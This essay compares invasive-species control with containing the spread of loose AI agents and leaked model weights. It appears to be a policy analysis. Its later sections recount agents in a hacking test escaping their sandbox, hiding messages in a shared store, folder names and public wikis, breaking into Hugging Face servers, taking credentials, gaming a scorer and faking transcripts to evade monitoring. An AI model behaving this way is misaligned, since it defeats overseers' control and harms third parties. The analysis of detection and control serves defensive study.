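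Payment firms may already do more to slow the spread of agents than any AI law does. Banks and card companies have to verify their customers under rules against money laundering, and such checks hampered the models tested in RepliBench. The checks don't stop an agent that steals computing power or has a human open the account.

The California law and the EU code also put no duty on a website that only hosts other people's models, or on a cloud company that rents out servers without developing models itself. These firms can enforce their own terms of service. For example, a provider of hosted models can refuse requests from text-file agents, though it would first need a way to identify them.

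When a loose agent does harm, the victim needs to know whom to sue. Tang and Saadé find that the laws on human agents and their employers, defective products and contracts give only partial guidance. These laws all assume that a person authorised a particular act, but an AI agent may choose its own steps long after a person gave it a goal. Tang and Saadé therefore want people to be able to withdraw an agent's permission to act when its behaviour changes. This would work for an agent whose owner still controls the accounts it uses, but not for a copy that has obtained its own accounts.

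### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most capable models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the proposals share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It is the closest of the three bills to Australia's system for new plants, and it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

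The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, because a model can exfiltrate itself or be stolen before any public launch. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims of a loose agent could sue its developer if they could trace the model. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and open-weight models could go through several generations in that time.

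None of the three would override stricter state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). As recently as June 2026, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress had passed that version, SB 53 and the Illinois law might have lost their force with nothing equally strict to replace them.

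### Florida's python laws as a model

*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025), published a year before the TIME article, is the most detailed attempt to apply invasive species law to AI. Stone and Stone start from the Burmese pythons of the Everglades and ask what the law should do about machines that keep working after their owners abandon them. Their examples include a driverless taxi that pays for its own electricity out of fares and a robot mower that keeps cutting the grass after the household moves away.

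Florida sorts wild animals into three classes. Nobody may keep a tiger or a chimpanzee as a pet, keeping an alligator requires a $140 annual permit, and most other species require a free permit or none. Releasing a foreign species without a permit is illegal. Since 2017, a state programme has also paid contracted python hunters an hourly wage, plus $50 for each python longer than four feet, more for each extra foot, and $200 for each active nest.

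Stone and Stone propose a similar set of duties for machines:

- Inventors, manufacturers, importers and owners of risky machines would need licences, and regulators would test each design before sale.
- Each machine would carry a tag linked to a register, so that anyone who found it could identify its owner.
- Uncontrolled release could be a crime, and some machines would need a kill switch or parts that wear out.
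- Owners or makers would pay a deposit or buy insurance in advance, partly to fund bounties for whoever captures an abandoned machine.

Under the proposed definition, a machine counts as abandoned if its last registered owner disclaims it or can no longer show control over it. An agency could test control by telling the owner to give the machine an instruction and checking whether it complies in time. Of the proposals, the advance payment draws most on Florida's mistakes. Nobody knows who released the first snakes there, so the state has nobody to sue and taxpayers fund the hunt.

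The article covers only devices that can affect the physical world, though its definition is wide enough to include a thermostat. Some of its ideas would carry over to software. For example, a developer could pay into a clean-up fund before publishing weights. Login credentials that expire unless the owner renews them would work rather like parts that wear out, at least for an agent that depends on a hosted model.

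Other ideas in the Florida model depend on each object being in one place. A caged python can't also be in the swamp, but an agent's owner could pass the control test with the original while a copy ran somewhere else. Tags are also weak, because anyone who holds a text file or a weight file can edit the tag out. A hunter can claim a bounty by handing in a dead snake, but deleting a weight file proves nothing about other copies, and the claimant could make a thousand more to claim on. For weights, the useful part of the Florida model is therefore what happens before release.

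Stone and Stone call even the campaign against snakes a losing battle. Florida put Burmese pythons on its list of high-risk reptiles in 2021, about two decades after they were known to be breeding in the Everglades. Permits and bounties would need to come much earlier for AI than they did for pythons, as Stone and Stone also point out.

### The least careful participant

All these rules apply to some developers and some countries. Economists have a standard way of thinking about protection that has gaps in it. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island on which each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so building the others higher achieves nothing. If x₁ to xₙ are the heights of the walls, the island's protection is

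min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Preventing spread is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on the smallest contribution rather than on the total, as it does for most shared goods. *Biological Invasion Risks and the Public Good* (2002), by Charles Perrings and colleagues, applies this idea to invasive species. If several countries trade freely with each other, a pest can enter through the one with the worst inspections and then reach the rest.

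Border controls and company security are less absolute than sea walls, since even careful ones sometimes fail. Suppose ten companies hold equally dangerous weights. Nine each have a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, and the tenth has a 30% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 36%. If the nine careful companies all halve their risk, the chance of a leak falls only to 33%. If the tenth company instead cuts its risk to 1%, the chance falls to just under 10%.

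Model weights probably make the problem worse in one respect. A pest that enters through a country with lax controls still has to travel, which gives neighbouring countries time to prepare, and seas and climates protect some places permanently. A published weight file can be copied around the world within hours, and it doesn't pass through a single checkpoint like the seaway into the Great Lakes.

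In another respect the problem is milder, because sloppy security at a company with weaker models does not expose the strongest ones. A model's security depends only on the people and firms that hold it, though there may be many of them. In January 2024 a language model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked it.

This protection is temporary. Keeping the weights of Claude Mythos Preview secret gave defenders five months to repair software before the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched that model in an important hacking ability. The delay was worth having, but secrecy could keep the ability scarce only until another developer released a model that had it. Over a year or more, the weakest-link problem applies to capabilities about as strongly as it does to pests.

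Companies also vary widely in how careful they are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The grades cover safety in general, so they don't measure how well companies guard their weights. But preventing spread is a weakest-link problem, so the three failures matter more than the growing number of frameworks.

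The usual remedy in invasion economics is for rich countries to help pay for inspections in poor ones. This works because the poor countries don't want the pest either. Similar funding could help a small AI company that wants to prevent theft but cannot afford level 3. It would not stop a company from publishing its weights on purpose. That would take a rule or an agreement on publication itself, covering every country with a developer close to the frontier.

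## What do inspection stations catch, and what could a digital one catch?

Inspection stations probably catch more than half of the mussel-carrying boats on the highways they cover, but enough get past to start new populations. Idaho had been inspecting boats for 14 years when quagga mussels, close relatives of the zebra mussel, turned up in its stretch of the Snake River in 2023. AI developers, model-hosting sites and cloud companies already run some partial checkpoints. The most promising is a limit on how fast data can leave a developer's computers, because weight files are large and the developer controls the outgoing connections.

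### What happens at the roadside

Biologists found quagga mussels in Lake Mead, Nevada, in January 2007. The western states now share a standard for inspecting and cleaning boats, the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Uniform Minimum Protocols and Standards for Watercraft Inspection and Decontamination Programs* (2016).

In Idaho, anyone passing an open station with a boat must stop every time. According to the Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *Watercraft inspections and Requirements*, the rule also covers kayaks, paddleboards and anything else that has touched the water, such as waders, life jackets and duck decoys. Each station has two inspectors. One asks where the boat has been while the other starts looking it over. Boats that are clean, drained and dry get through quickly. Inspectors search longer if they find standing water, dirt or weeds, and if they suspect mussels,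 they wash the boat with hot water for free.

Montana's inspectors always search in the same order: hull and trailer, engine, anchor and interior compartments, and finally any water on board, which they drain. Mussel larvae can travel in that water, and adults can live out of water for up to 30 days. If inspectors find mussels, they clean the boat on the spot and the owner has to keep it dry for 30 days, according to Montana Fish Wildlife & Parks' *AIS Prevention Report 2025*. A supervisor then checks the boat again before it may launch.

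Under the shared standard, ten seconds of spray at 60 °C kills all adult zebra mussels. In *Effectiveness of aquatic invasive species prevention efforts*, Angell, Bajzc and colleagues (2022) watched seven boat cleanings with a thermal camera and found, in preliminary results, that fewer than half of the boats reached the required temperature.

### What inspectors find

Very few boats carry mussels. The table uses the two states' own figures and, for Oregon, those in Dailyfly's *Invasive mussels found on boat entering Oregon from Arizona*.

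| State | Period | Boats inspected | Boats with mussels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Since 2009 | More than 1,000,000 | 413 | About 1 in 2,400 |
| Oregon | Since 2010 | 246,748 | 185 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Montana | 2025 | 125,928 | 38 | About 1 in 3,300 |

In 2025, Montana's inspectors found 7,460 boats that were not clean, drained and dry, or about 196 for every boat with mussels. Most owners of those 7,460 boats lost only a little time.

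Montana intercepted 17 fouled boats in 2017, 61 in 2021 and 38 in 2025. The drop after 2021 could mean that fewer fouled boats are on the road or that inspectors are missing more of them, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### How many boats get past

The share of fouled boats that a station stops is its coverage (the share of boats that inspectors examine) times its sensitivity (the share of the fouled boats they examine that they recognise as fouled). If coverage is 80% and sensitivity is 90%, the station stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of fouled boats, and the other 28% get past.

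*A hybrid gravity and route choice model to assess vector traffic* (Fischer, Beck and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 80% of boaters stopped at British Columbia's stations in 2015 and 2016, although the law required all of them to. Montana reports that over 95% of motorised boats stop. Wardens there chase some of the others. In 2024 a warden pulled over a ski boat that had passed a station near Anaconda without stopping, and it had mussels on it (KGVO, *Montana FWP Intercepts Mussel-Fouled Boat That Skipped Inspection*, 2024).

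These percentages leave out boats that never pass an open station. Montana sends interviewers to boat ramps to find them. At Flathead Lake in 2025, they conducted 1,652 interviews and found 124 boats, or 7.5%, that had missed a required inspection. Most of the 124 came from other lakes in Montana, where the risk is low, but 50 came from other states or Canada. Twelve had travelled at night, and 18 were small craft that people carried inside their vehicles.

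Most of Idaho's stations still open only in daylight. In the summer of 2017 the state tried keeping one open around the clock. *Watercraft Inspection Station Analysis 2018* (Kim, May and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer boats came at night, though sometimes a substantial number did. Station managers were reluctant to extend the hours because some sites are remote, with no electricity and poor phone coverage.

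*Managing aquatic invasions* (2020) calculates where British Columbia should put its inspection stations and when to open them. Boat traffic there is concentrated on a few highways, so about half of the 2017 budget would pay for inspecting half of the high-risk boats. Inspecting many more would be expensive, because the remaining boats use minor roads or travel at night, when traffic is a fifteenth of its afternoon peak and a shift costs over 50% more. Even an unlimited budget couldn't raise the share inspected above 80%, because only 80% of drivers stop. The paper suggests that persuading more drivers to stop may be a better use of money than adding stations.

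Sensitivity is harder to estimate. The Government of Alberta's *Conservation K-9 Program* describes a controlled trial in which trained inspectors missed up to 25% of the boats with mussels, while sniffer dogs found them all. If stations check 80% of fouled boats, inspectors who miss 25% of those stop only 60% of the total, while dogs stop 80%.

In another test, Angell (2023, *Cost-effectiveness of aquatic invasive species prevention techniques*) placed weeds, zebra mussels and water fleas on a boat and asked 144 people to clean it as they normally would. Inspectors removed 79% of the organisms on average, hot-water crews 84% and ordinary boaters 56%. These figures aren't quite sensitivity, because an inspector who finds one mussel on a real boat will impound the boat and keep looking. But they show how much stays on a boat that has officially passed, even when the people cleaning it know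 they are in a study.

### How mussels reached the Snake River

In 2023, Idaho officials found quagga mussels in the Snake River near Twin Falls. The state considers boats and gear moving overland the main way mussels spread, so the most likely source is a boat that inspectors missed or never saw.

A rough calculation shows why this needn't mean the stations were badly run. Suppose Idaho's stations stopped 72% of fouled boats, as in the example above. The 413 they caught would then imply about 574 in all, of which 161 got past. In Montana, 38% of fouled boats were on their way to launch in the state. If the share was the same in Idaho, 61 of the missed boats would have launched there. If each boat had a 1% chance of founding a population (an invented figure), the establishment formula used earlier gives a 46% chance that at least one did. Without stations, the chance would have been 89%.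 Some of the 413 were caught after 2023, so this is only an illustration, but stations could roughly halve the risk over 17 years and still leave it close to 50%.

Idaho has been trying to eradicate quagga mussels since 2023, mainly with copper, but found them again in 2024, 2025 and August 2026 (Corbin (2026), *Quagga mussels detected again in Idaho, but numbers are down*). The affected stretch of river shrank from 7.2 miles in 2024 to 3.5 miles in 2025, according to the Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 Watercraft Inspections*. In 2026, crews found 77% fewer larvae than the year before, but nobody has ever eradicated quagga mussels once they were detected, according to OPB's *How Idaho hopes to eradicate its quagga mussel invasion* (2026). In October, officials told legislators that the state had to continue its eradication effort (Dawson (2026), *Idaho ag leader shares latest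 quagga treatment details with lawmakers*).

Every boat that enters or leaves the infested stretch of the Snake River must now have a hot wash, and in 2025 Idaho carried out more than 24,000 of its 173,853 inspections at the river. The state had 24 stations in 2025, up from 18 in 2018, and out-of-state boats now need an inspection before they launch. The failure has also made work for neighbouring states. In 2025, 124 boats that had last been in the Snake River passed through Montana's stations, more than from any other water on Montana's list of infested places, though only a small part of that river is infested.

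### Why leakage takes random checks to measure

A port that catches 560 infested shipments of plants in a year can't tell from that number whether it caught nearly all of them or very few. To find out, it has to thoroughly search a random sample of shipments, including ones that don't look suspicious. Suppose 100,000 shipments arrive, and thorough searches of 1,000 random ones find 20 infested, or 2%. Then about 2,000 of the 100,000 are infested, so the inspectors caught about 28% of them and missed the other 72%.

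The totals in this example are invented, but the percentages match a real result. *Pest risk assessment of Radopholus similis for the EU territory* reports that Liebhold and other researchers compared ordinary US inspections of live plants in 2009 with a separate random sampling programme, and found that the inspectors caught about 28%. It also notes that each US inspector handles an average of 43 million plants a year, or about six a second during working hours, which is too many to look at most of them. A British study traced outbreaks of a disease on strawberry farms back to imported plants, and estimated that border inspections had caught about half.

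Inspectors can intercept many pests and still miss many others. US officials have recorded more than 500,000 insect interceptions since 1985. Yet when inspectors searched 730 aircraft, a random 1% of those landing at Miami in 1998 and 1999, they found live insects on about 10% of them, according to *Zero-tolerance biosecurity protects high-conservation-value island nature reserve*. Many countries can't calculate what share of their inspections find a pest because they don't record searches that find nothing, according to *Pest risk assessment of Spodoptera frugiperda for the European Union*.

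The island reserve avoided the problem by inspecting everything. Over six years, its staff carried out more than 600,000 inspections of incoming cargo, averaging about two and a half hours each. American ports, by comparison, inspect about 2% of cargo.

Random checks need large samples when pests are rare. If 1% of shipments are infested, the chance that n random ones are all clean is 0.99^n, which drops below 5% when n reaches 299. Inspectors therefore need to check about 300 shipments to be 95% sure of finding an infested one, or about 400 if they miss a quarter of infestations. At Montana's rate of one boat with mussels in 3,300, they would need to check about 10,000 boats. There were enough interviews at Flathead Lake to measure how many boats miss inspection, but far too few to measure how many mussels arrive.

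A cheaper way to test sensitivity is to send through something whose contents the tester knows, as Angell did. Montana has also hired "secret shoppers", who take boats through its stations undercover and note how inspectors treat them. Yellowstone Public Radio reported that the shoppers noticed some mistakes, and the state then repeated its training.

### Three digital checkpoints

Boat inspection works as well as it does because most boats travel on a few highways, inspectors can see and touch what they are looking for, the law requires drivers to stop, and hot water kills mussels without damaging the boat. Digital checkpoints meet some of these conditions better than others.

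| Condition | Data leaving a developer's data centre | Uploads to model-hosting sites | Customers of cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few crossing points | Yes | A few large sites and many small ones | A few large providers and many small ones |
| Visible cargo | The size of a transfer | The files, but little of how the model will behave | Identity, payments and usage, but not the customer's programs |
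| Duty to stop | The company's own rules | The site's own terms | Payment checks; few duties specific to AI |
| Harmless treatment | Yes, staff can hold a transfer | Yes, before anyone downloads the file | Only if the suspicion is right |
| Status in 2026 | In use, without outside inspection | Malware scans in use; checks for stolen weights only an idea | Payment checks in use; identity checks aimed at AI mostly proposals |

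**Traffic leaving a developer.** In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. The limit works because weight files are large. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave, which gives security staff time to notice and stop it. Staff can also hold a suspicious transfer while somebody checks it, and a false alarm only causes a delay. Because the developer owns the network, it can stop traffic without needing a law, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of how well the limit works.

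The limit suits weight files, whether a thief or the model itself is sending them. It would not stop an agent made of a few text files. It also would not have detected the OpenAI agents that got out of their test in July 2026, because their weights did not move.

**Uploads to hosting sites.** Hugging Face already scans uploaded files for malicious code, which protects the downloader's computer. The scan isn't designed to detect stolen models. For that, developers would have to give the site some kind of fingerprint of their unreleased weights to compare with each upload. Scanning for malicious code also can't find hidden behaviour like that of the models in *Sleeper Agents*.

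False alarms would be a bigger burden at a digital station than at the roadside. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If a test for stolen weights wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review more than 20,000 legitimate models and might find no stolen ones.

Cloud providers check payments and look for fraud, but they mostly look at who the customer is rather than what the customer runs. This is like inspecting a boat driver's licence but not the boat. Customers have good reasons not to want their servers inspected, since many of them rent servers to handle confidential data.

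Two proposals would go further. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, suggested that cloud companies verify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The first would miss a spreading agent, which needs only a few chips, and the second, like the chip licensing rule of November 2026, would miss one using an American identity. Suspending an account is also harsher than a hot wash, because a legitimate business suspended by mistake could lose its website or records until the mistake is corrected.

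Unlike roadside stations, computers can check every transfer, upload or customer at any hour for little extra money. A digital checkpoint can therefore cover nearly everything that passes through it, which leaves sensitivity as the main unknown. There seem to be no public leakage figures for any of the three. A developer could measure its own leakage by trying to send out harmless dummy files as large as its weights and counting how many its staff stop. A cloud company could verify a random sample of accounts more thoroughly than usual.

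How much leakage is tolerable depends on what the checkpoint is meant to stop. A checkpoint that stops 72% of attempts is poor protection for a weight file, because three independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one copy out, and one is enough. The same rate could be enough for agents that have to pass the checkpoint every time they copy themselves. If each agent would otherwise make three copies before it lost its machine, the checkpoint would cut that to 0.84 on average, and the population would shrink. This works only if nearly all the copying goes through the checkpoint. Customer checks at cloud companies can't ensure that while agents can steal computing power instead.

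## How early must a spread be found, and would anyone notice?

People have to find a spread while they can still remove all of it. They may have years to find a slow tree pest, but perhaps only days to find software that copies itself. In the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, somebody noticed odd activity within about two weeks, but recognising what it was took longer. The public heard about one of the incidents more than three months after it began.

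### Finding a pest and acting on it

In 1984 about one square metre of a tropical seaweed, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, was growing in the sea below Monaco's oceanographic museum. Nobody removed it. By 1989 it covered about a hectare, and it later spread along the coasts of several Mediterranean countries. In June 2000 divers found the same seaweed in a lagoon near San Diego. Public agencies formed a joint team with the power company that owned the lagoon, and crews began treatment 17 days after the discovery, covering the seaweed with plastic sheets and pumping chlorine underneath. Officials declared it eradicated in 2006.

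Agencies can lose weeks deciding who is in charge and who pays. Australian governments and farm industries settled much of this in advance with a 2005 agreement called the Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed. Under the deed, members must report a suspected new pest within 24 hours. Governments pay the full shared cost of responding to a pest that mainly threatens the public or the environment, and 20% for one that mainly threatens a single industry. Growers whose crops have to be destroyed receive compensation, so they have less reason to hide an outbreak.

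Survey teams usually start where arrivals are most likely, such as ports, warehouses and plant nurseries. Traps work well for insects that follow a scent, like the spongy moth, but much less well for the Asian longhorned beetle, which kills maples. Residents, not survey crews, found that beetle in Brooklyn in 1996, Chicago in 1998 and Worcester, Massachusetts, in 2008. By the time it was found in Worcester, it had probably been there for about ten years.

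Crews can look for an aquatic species by filtering a water sample and testing it for environmental DNA, which animals shed in skin and waste. *"Sight-unseen" detection of rare aquatic species using environmental DNA* (Jerde, Mahon and colleagues, 2011) reports that this method found Asian carp DNA in the canals around Chicago, closer to Lake Michigan than crews with nets and electric fishing gear had found the fish. A positive test doesn't prove that a live fish is there, because barges and bird droppings can also carry the DNA.

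Public reports cost little and cover places no survey reaches, but most of them are wrong. When giant hornets turned up in Washington State, residents sent in thousands of reports, and officials confirmed very few.

All three methods have rough counterparts for AI agents. Security teams can set up deliberately weak servers as traps, investigators can search the web for text that agents leave behind, and website owners can notice strange visitors. The 2026 incidents tested the last two.

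### What a delay costs

A population that doubles at a steady rate grows, before anyone finds it, by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The seaweed off Monaco grew about 10,000-fold in five years, which is roughly 13 doublings, or one every four and a half months. A pest that doubles every year and goes unnoticed for a year has only grown twofold. A group of AI agents that doubled every day would grow about a billionfold in 30 days, though it would run out of computing power long before then.

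Nobody has observed such a rate. In the closest laboratory result, a worm that Guan and colleagues released reached about 20 machines within a week on a small, artificially vulnerable network.

The delay in the formula lasts until someone stops the growth, so detecting a spread on the first day gains nothing if the people who learn of it decide to wait.

### How much searching is worth paying for

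More searching finds a population while it is smaller and cheaper to remove, but small populations are the hardest to find. In *Optimal detection and control strategies for invasive species management* (2007), Mehta, Haight and colleagues modelled a manager who first chooses how hard to search and then, once the species is found, how hard to fight it. They concluded that the best search effort depends mainly on how easy the species is to detect and on its biology.

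In *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* (2012), Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues looked for the long-term search effort that minimises the combined cost of searching, eradication and damage when new populations keep arriving in unknown locations. They found that managers can save a great deal by taking account of where searching is cheap and where new populations are likely.

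In an invented example of the trade-off, one new patch of a pest arrives each year, at a random time. Removing a patch costs $10,000 at first, and the cost doubles every year. A survey costs $60,000 and finds every patch.

| Survey every | Surveys, per year | Removal, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $60,000 | $14,400 | $74,400 |
| 2 years | $30,000 | $21,600 | $51,600 |
| 3 years | $20,000 | $33,700 | $53,700 |
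| 4 years | $15,000 | $54,100 | $69,100 |
| 5 years | $12,000 | $89,400 | $101,400 |

A survey every two years is the cheapest of these. If ten patches arrived each year, a yearly survey would be cheapest. If one patch still arrived each year but doubled every month, the best interval would fall to between four and five months, and the total cost would rise to about $229,000 a year.

Nobody can fill in such a table for AI agents, because nobody knows how often they would arrive or how fast they would grow. Computers can search logs continuously and cheaply, which favours frequent searching. The main expense is people who understand the alerts and can act on them.

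### The Hugging Face break-in

In mid-2026 OpenAI used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and kept each agent in an isolated environment, but all the agents could fetch software from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store on 12 May, during an earlier training run, asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

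People at OpenAI saw signs of this three times before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance.

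Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

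More than 50 agents had found the new board within a few hours of its first message, so the number that had ever used it doubled between four and five times in about five days. This is close to daily doubling, but the number grew because more agents joined the board. OpenAI had started all of them, and they made no new copies of themselves.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face's security team first asked Claude models to analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack code. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own hardware, and reconstructed about 17,600 events.

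Hugging Face told the public about the break-in on 16 July. Scientific American reported that the company recognised the attacker as a swarm of AI agents but did not know which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert that finally prompted OpenAI to act came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. It concerned unusual activity by accounts linked to the software store, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and had seen the name of OpenAI's software store during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

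OpenAI was partly lucky, because the attack that set off the 19 July alert was on its own computers and did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. Without that attack, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the break-in to its source.

The weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so staff could switch the agents off once they understood what was happening. But they reported that all work with the suspect model family was shut down on 23 July, but later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

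### The German wiki

A second group of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents apparently had permission to read the web but not to post on it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that some old wiki software accepts edits through the same kind of request that a browser uses to read a page, which let the agents post while seeming only to read.

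The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. The site's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and treated them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, sharing answers and ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions. On 19 June they detected that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically and started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The moderator spent some time every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026).

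Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that it stopped soon after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who studied the site took this as evidence that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, some people at OpenAI knew more than two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face that agents were using a public message board. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki.

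Outsiders worked out what had happened only in late August. Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an independent researcher, were searching the internet for unauthorised agents. According to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the pair recognised the agents by their speed and their focus on the kinds of question AI companies use in tests. About half the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs pointed to Microsoft computers that OpenAI sometimes uses. Reuters published the story on 4 September. Its sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

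Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites quickly. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he was sharing new sites within hours. By 9 September, Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23 more, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

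After a first find, pest managers similarly search the surrounding area to learn how far the species has spread. Online, volunteers can do this in hours. But these agents were easy to find because they had left readable text on public pages, often under revealing names. A copy running quietly on somebody's TV box would leave no such text.

The weights stayed on OpenAI's computers here too, and nothing was multiplying, but the delays still give an idea of how long a real spread might have to grow. The last column applies the formula to a hypothetical population that doubles every week.

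| From | To | Days | Growth at weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First posts on the wiki, 24 May | Moderator notices, 2 June | 9 | 2.4-fold |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11 | 3-fold |
| First note in OpenAI's store, 12 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 68 | 840-fold |
| First posts on the wiki, 24 May | Public told, 4 September | 103 | 27,000-fold |

### Poor engineering or a new danger

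Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face incident with "very basic engineering practices" that it neglected. She thinks the models had no autonomy or intent, and that talk of rogue machines hides this neglect and helps the company avoid responsibility.

If Khlaaf is right, developers need ordinary monitoring and somebody on duty with the authority to stop a test, rather than a new science of detection. OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports her, especially the alert of 27 June, when staff found the message board and let the run continue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said he was surprised that OpenAI had not previously monitored an agent's whole sequence of actions, and that such monitoring should be standard.

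Other details suggest that basic engineering would not have been enough. In early July, the responders followed much of good practice by rebuilding the store and blocking the known flaws. But agents were back on the internet within two days, and they later got round OpenAI's network controls through a previously unknown flaw.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR's team found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained successful fakes, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small, and OpenAI says they did not affect the logs its monitors use. Still, unlike an invasive beetle, an AI agent can tamper with evidence of what it did, so investigators will need records that agents can't reach.

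*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, which is a much more alarmed view than Khlaaf's. The two views differ mostly about future agents. Both are compatible with what happened in this incident, where the alarms worked but the response failed.

OpenAI now uses AI monitors that read models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate in hindsight. The method may also become less effective because, according to Nolan, OpenAI found in tests that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals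 substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

### Warning signs

In February 2026, before either incident, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a list of signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed the method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what would signal an attack and then watch for it. They chose seven indicators:

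- scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- deceiving people
- avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission, such as access rights or outside help
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time.

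Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control measures have failed.

The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale because the scale separates tests from real use, and this was a controlled test that got out. The test setting would suggest level 1. But the agents coordinated against restrictions, took passwords and faked transcripts, which is at least three indicators with concealment and real damage, as at level 4.

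The indicators describe how a system behaves. To detect a spread, investigators would also need to know how many copies are running, where they are and how fast the number is changing. Copying weights to another server would count as a sign under the list, but the levels don't depend on the number of copies. Most of the signs are also visible mainly in a developer's own logs, while the wiki moderator had only a page of strange text.

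### Reporting a beetle and reporting an agent

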